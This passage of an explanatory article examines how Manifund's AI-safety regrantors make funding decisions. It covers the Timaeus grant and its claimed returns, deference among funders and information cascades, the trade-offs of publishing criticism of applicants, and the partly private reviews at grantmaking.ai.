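The regrantors' comments on Trazzi's and Booker's proposals were largely sceptical. Manifund prefers to highlight Timaeus, a research group that regrantors endorsed before anyone else had funded its research. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues asked for funding for a six-month study of developmental interpretability. They wanted to understand neural networks by looking for phase transitions, abrupt changes during training that may give a network its internal structure. Four regrantors gave $143,200 in total. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who had mentored Hoogland at MATS, gave the most, and Ryan Kidd, Marcus Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg gave the rest.

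SFF gave Timaeus about $500,000 that autumn, or $455,000 according to Manifund's *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Coefficient Giving followed with grants of $2 million and $1.5 million in 2025. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, an alignment research organisation. Coefficient Giving gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far.

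### Did the comments bring in the money?

In 2025 Manifund wrote that early public comments from Hubinger and Kidd "likely helped Timaeus raise more from SFF". In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson quotes Hoogland as saying that other funders "could easily see who was backing our work and why", and that he was "pretty sure" this played a significant role in the later grants. Hoogland knows how his own fundraising went, but he doesn't mention anyone at SFF telling him that the comments mattered.

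Nobody can separate the effect of the comments from that of the $143,200 that came with them and the strength of the team. The money let Timaeus start months earlier, which gave it more to show other funders. The team had already published its research plan and run a conference for about 140 people online and 40 in person. According to its original proposal on Manifund, it had also applied to SFF, so SFF would have had an application to assess even without the comments. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, conceded that Timaeus would probably have got the later funding anyway. The comments may still have improved its chances or increased the amount.

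Public endorsements did not guarantee success on Manifund itself. Timaeus later asked donors there for $670,000 and received $80,680, according to its *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026). Abramovitch had already ruled out further grants for the time being because SFF had stepped in. Other small donors may have reasoned the same way, so the shortfall is weak evidence of what they thought of the research.

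Manifund also has an interest in the story, because it uses Timaeus to raise money for regranting. Its 2026 appeal lists the grant first among its successes and repeats an estimate that the regrantors' stake would have grown 53-fold if Timaeus had been a start-up. Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divided that by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023. The regrantors' $143,200 would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting up to that point.

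The estimate is fragile. Resolution's *announcing our usd160m grant from coefficient giving* explains that $52 million of the money depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the other $108 million reduces the return to 36-fold and the stake to about $5.16 million, slightly less than the regranting budget. The estimate also measures an early grant's success by how much later funders gave. If those funders were partly following the regrantors, the return reflects the regrantors' influence as well as their judgment.

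### Regrantors who rely on one another

Abramovitch gave Timaeus $10,000 to help it pass a $125,000 threshold. He praised the researchers and thought they offered good value, but wrote that he was "not equipped to judge" the merits of singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the project.

When Abramovitch gave Joseph Bloom $25,000, the first reason he listed was that Bloom had been Neel Nanda's top choice in the Nonlinear Network, a network of AI safety funders. He had other evidence too, as Bloom helped maintain a leading interpretability software package and taught on a training programme. A few months later, Abramovitch completed the funding for another researcher, Lawrence Chan, after seeing endorsements from Nanda and Hubinger. He noted that Nanda's endorsement had "worked out fantastically" for Bloom.

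Abramovitch was using Bloom's unfinished project as evidence of Nanda's judgement before anyone could know how the grant would turn out. In a progress report on Manifund from around the same time, Bloom wrote that his research had gone more slowly than expected and that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle" much. With his funders' agreement, he switched to sparse autoencoders, a tool for picking out concepts inside a network, and worked under Nanda's supervision. The grant later turned out well. Many researchers now use Bloom's tools, and he leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

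He doesn't always follow other people. He gave $8,500 to one interpretability researcher because he knew the researcher well and doubted that other funders would see how clever he was. Deferring to Nanda on interpretability is also sensible for someone without the expertise, but it becomes a problem when people count the follower's opinion as an independent one. Another regrantor from 2023 recalled feeling considerable self-doubt at first, then gaining confidence partly because colleagues agreed with or deferred to the regrantor's reasoning, though a colleague who simply defers has not checked that reasoning.

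### How one opinion can count many times

To see how an information cascade works, suppose that half of all proposals are good and that any funder judging alone is right 70% of the time. Funders can see what earlier funders did but not why, and they fund a project only if it is more likely to be good than bad.

Ana likes a proposal and funds it. Ben also likes it and funds it. If he had disliked it, his opinion would have cancelled out Ana's and he would have kept his money. Carla dislikes it, but the two favourable opinions outweigh hers and leave a 70% chance that the project is good, so she funds it anyway. Dan realises that Carla would have funded it whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her grant and faces the same choice she did.

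After ten grants, the project seems to have ten supporters, but only Ana's and Ben's opinions carry any information, so the odds that it is good are a little over five to one. If all ten had judged it independently, the odds would be nearly 4,800 to one.

Now suppose Ana posts a criticism instead. Ben likes the proposal, but his opinion and hers cancel out, and a 50% chance that the proposal is good is not enough for him to fund it. Carla likes it too, but she knows Ben would have stayed away whatever he thought, so she has only Ana's opinion to weigh against her own, and she doesn't fund it either. Ana's comment alone can therefore stop a good project. She will mistakenly criticize 30% of good proposals, whereas there is only a 9% chance that she and Ben will both mistake a bad proposal for a good one and set off a run of grants.

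Criticism is more powerful in this example because funders do nothing when they are undecided. Manifund encourages its regrantors to take risks, and if they gave money when undecided, the result would be reversed. One endorsement would then start a run of grants, and it would take two criticisms to stop a good project. Mistaken criticism would still be harder to discover than a mistaken endorsement, because a project that never starts produces no results that could show the criticism was wrong.

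Regrantors can also read each other's reasons, which should help. Abramovitch's write-up, for example, makes clear that his $10,000 was not an endorsement of the theory. But people can miss such caveats. Richardson cited the support of several regrantors for Timaeus as a sign that "multiple different experts" thought it worth funding. He did not mention that one of them had said he couldn't judge the theory.

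Richardson also repeated a second-hand criticism of SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. Adam Gleave, a regrantor, had given it $100,000. Both Gleave and SaferAI had raised the concern that its leaders were relatively inexperienced for how fast it was growing. Richardson did not know the team but took this "as given", and listed the grant among three that may not have suited regranting. Gleave still supported the grant. SaferAI's honesty about a weakness had become part of the case against funding it, though Richardson made clear where the concern came from.

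### The case for keeping criticism private

An LTFF grantmaker has explained why funders often keep their reasons for rejection private, besides the time it takes to write them up. Other funders may treat one fund's subjective opinion as settled and start a cascade. A funder who criticises an individual applicant can seem to be "punching down" and may make people angry. Some assessments rely on private information. Promising people may also decide not to apply if they think the fund will share negative information about them.

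The grantmaker's anonymised examples include credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data, and another funder's doubts about a project leader's competence. Publishing such information could expose the people who supplied it, and the information could be wrong. In one case, the grantmaker noticed some worrying signs in an applicant's history and began to investigate, then learned that another funder had already provided the money. As far as the grantmaker could later tell, none of the worries came true. A public comment at the start would have cast unfounded suspicion on the applicant.

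The fund usually rejects a proposal because it thinks the likely results don't justify the cost, and it could say so without accusing anyone. But if it explained only these rejections, readers might begin to treat an unexplained one as a sign of misconduct.

Public comments can also hurt some applicants more than others. In the discussion of Manifund's launch, the commenter who raised the problem of rare names thought it would affect who applied. They suggested that Manifund could make sensitive information harder to find through Google without hiding it from the community.

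Regrantors can be criticized publicly too. In the same discussion, an anonymous critic objected to Manifund's choice of an inexperienced regrantor with a personal connection to its founder. The critic left out the names to make the comment harder to find, but another participant still thought most people would have found it hurtful. Someone else rewrote the comment as a question about how Manifund had made the choice. The question raised the same conflict of interest but left room for a good answer, and the critic could still have been harsher later if none came.

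None of the applicants in the cases described here has publicly reported losing a grant or a job because of a Manifund comment. Public criticism may still deter some people from applying, since those who read a harsh exchange and decide not to apply are much harder to find.

### The case for publishing it

Secrecy can also mislead funders. Several donors told one of LTFF's managers that they had backed projects because they were confident LTFF would fund them and thought they could provide the money faster. LTFF had already rejected several of those projects, and making the rejections public could have corrected the donors' assumption.

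The value of such warnings depends on how much harm a bad project can do. In a reply to the LTFF grantmaker, someone from Manifund imagined 100 projects, where one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them gives a net gain of 600 units. If instead two projects each do 1,000 units of good and three each do 1,000 units of harm, funding everything gives a net loss of 1,000 units, and careful screening becomes much more important.

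Manifund's representative thought that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm. That is a good argument for taking risks, but it also weakens the case for publishing criticism. In the first example, a comment that stops a harmful project prevents 100 units of harm, while a mistaken comment that stops the best project loses 1,000 units of good. Critics would have to stop ten harmful projects to make up for stopping the best one.

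Austin Chen's main argument for near-total openness was that it had been very good for Manifold, the prediction market company he co-founded. He would make an exception only for dangerous information, such as how to build a bomb. He wasn't very worried about the effect on applicants because Manifund was one small funder among several. That reason is weaker now that LTFF, one of the funders Manifund recommended for sensitive requests, is closing.

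Openness also puts pressure on regrantors. The regrantor who gained confidence from colleagues' support also wrote about deciding more carefully to avoid looking foolish in front of professional peers. Outsiders can't apply that pressure when a grant is confidential. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another regrantor, gave $200,000 to Epoch AI, a research group, for a new test of AI capabilities, but the proposal contained very little information. Richardson worried that the test might help companies build more powerful AI but did not have enough detail to judge.

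### A criticism with corrections: "Making God"

Trazzi, who is not a regrantor, wrote a very long criticism of "Making God" around the end of August 2025, soon after his own dispute with Abramovitch. Abramovitch had given $5,000 to the project, a documentary about AI risk. Trazzi put its total budget at $730,000 or more, which would be in roughly the top tenth for British documentaries, according to a survey of 74 film-makers. He went through the post-production costs line by line. About 27% of them, or $90,000, was for archive and stock footage, and he thought the team could film some of that material itself. He also saw a $40,000 reserve as a sign of loose planning.

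Some of Trazzi's points drew on knowledge that few donors had. The film's appeal, *Geoffrey Hinton & Yoshua Bengio Interviews Secured, Funding Still Needed*, listed the film's director as artistic director of Trazzi's own documentary. Trazzi wrote that the director had mostly done editing and motion graphics, with only about ten days of art direction. This was useful to donors, but it also cast public doubt on a named person's CV. Trazzi also assessed the interviewees' public speaking and reputations, although none of them had asked for money.

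He had posted and retracted two earlier comments. At the end of the final version, he explained that they had asked similar things "but contained errors". He did not say what the errors were, and his profile now shows only the word "retracted" in their place. Removing the comments stopped the mistakes from spreading, but anyone who had read them would not know which claims to disregard. He also said that he really wanted the film to succeed and didn't want readers to think it wasn't worth making.

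The film's producer, Connor Axiotes, does not appear to have replied on Manifund. He had given a detailed answer to an earlier request for accounts, listing about $140,000 raised over 12 months and about $500,000 still to raise. By March 2026 he had raised or secured about $1.6 million, and in July he announced that the film was fully funded. Trazzi's criticism didn't stop the project, though some of the money came from co-producers and private backers who may never have read the criticism.

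### Partly private reviews at grantmaking.ai

The funding database grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million grant round in June 2026. Anton Makiievskyi, who had asked Booker why he did not become a regrantor, provided the money, according to *Money, taste, dealflow, hustle, trust*. Manifund regrantors Kidd, Abramovitch and Gavin Leech reviewed the applications. Manifund agreed to handle the payments, according to its *Find funding, fast*.

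The organisers originally promised more openness. In April, Matt Brooks, who leads the site's development, wrote in *We're building grantmaking.ai* that all applications, reviews and funding decisions would be public. Chris Leong asked how carefully the team had considered the downsides. Brooks acknowledged that "public criticism could harm people and projects" and suggested that the site might show negative comments only to verified funders. Leong said he would continue by private message and post his comment publicly later.

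By the launch, applicants could keep some sensitive details private. Brooks (2026) explained in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* that funders could ask to see private comments from reviewers and other funders. This keeps some criticism away from future employers and search engines. But Brooks did not offer applicants the same access, and they can't correct mistakes in comments they can't see. Trazzi, by contrast, could challenge Abramovitch's estimate of his channel's viewing time because Abramovitch had published it.

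Some of the reviewers' recommendations are public. By August, the round's page on Manifund listed $557,800 paid to 18 projects and $239,650 offered to eight more. Eight of the 26 grants had short notes crediting a reviewer or linking to a recommendation, and six of those notes credited Leech alone.

The organisers also set aside $100,000 of the budget for the best commenters to give away as regrantors. This could attract useful reviews, but it also gives commenters a reason to impress the people choosing the winners, much as Booker had feared he would do as a regrantor. In July a reader warned that reviewers might give too much weight to the first few comments or to well-known names, and suggested collecting everyone's initial opinions privately, then seeing how they changed after the discussion. In the example above, this would have recorded Carla's doubts before she saw that Ana and Ben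 had given money. The organisers shared the concern and replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another, but had decided against it for this round.
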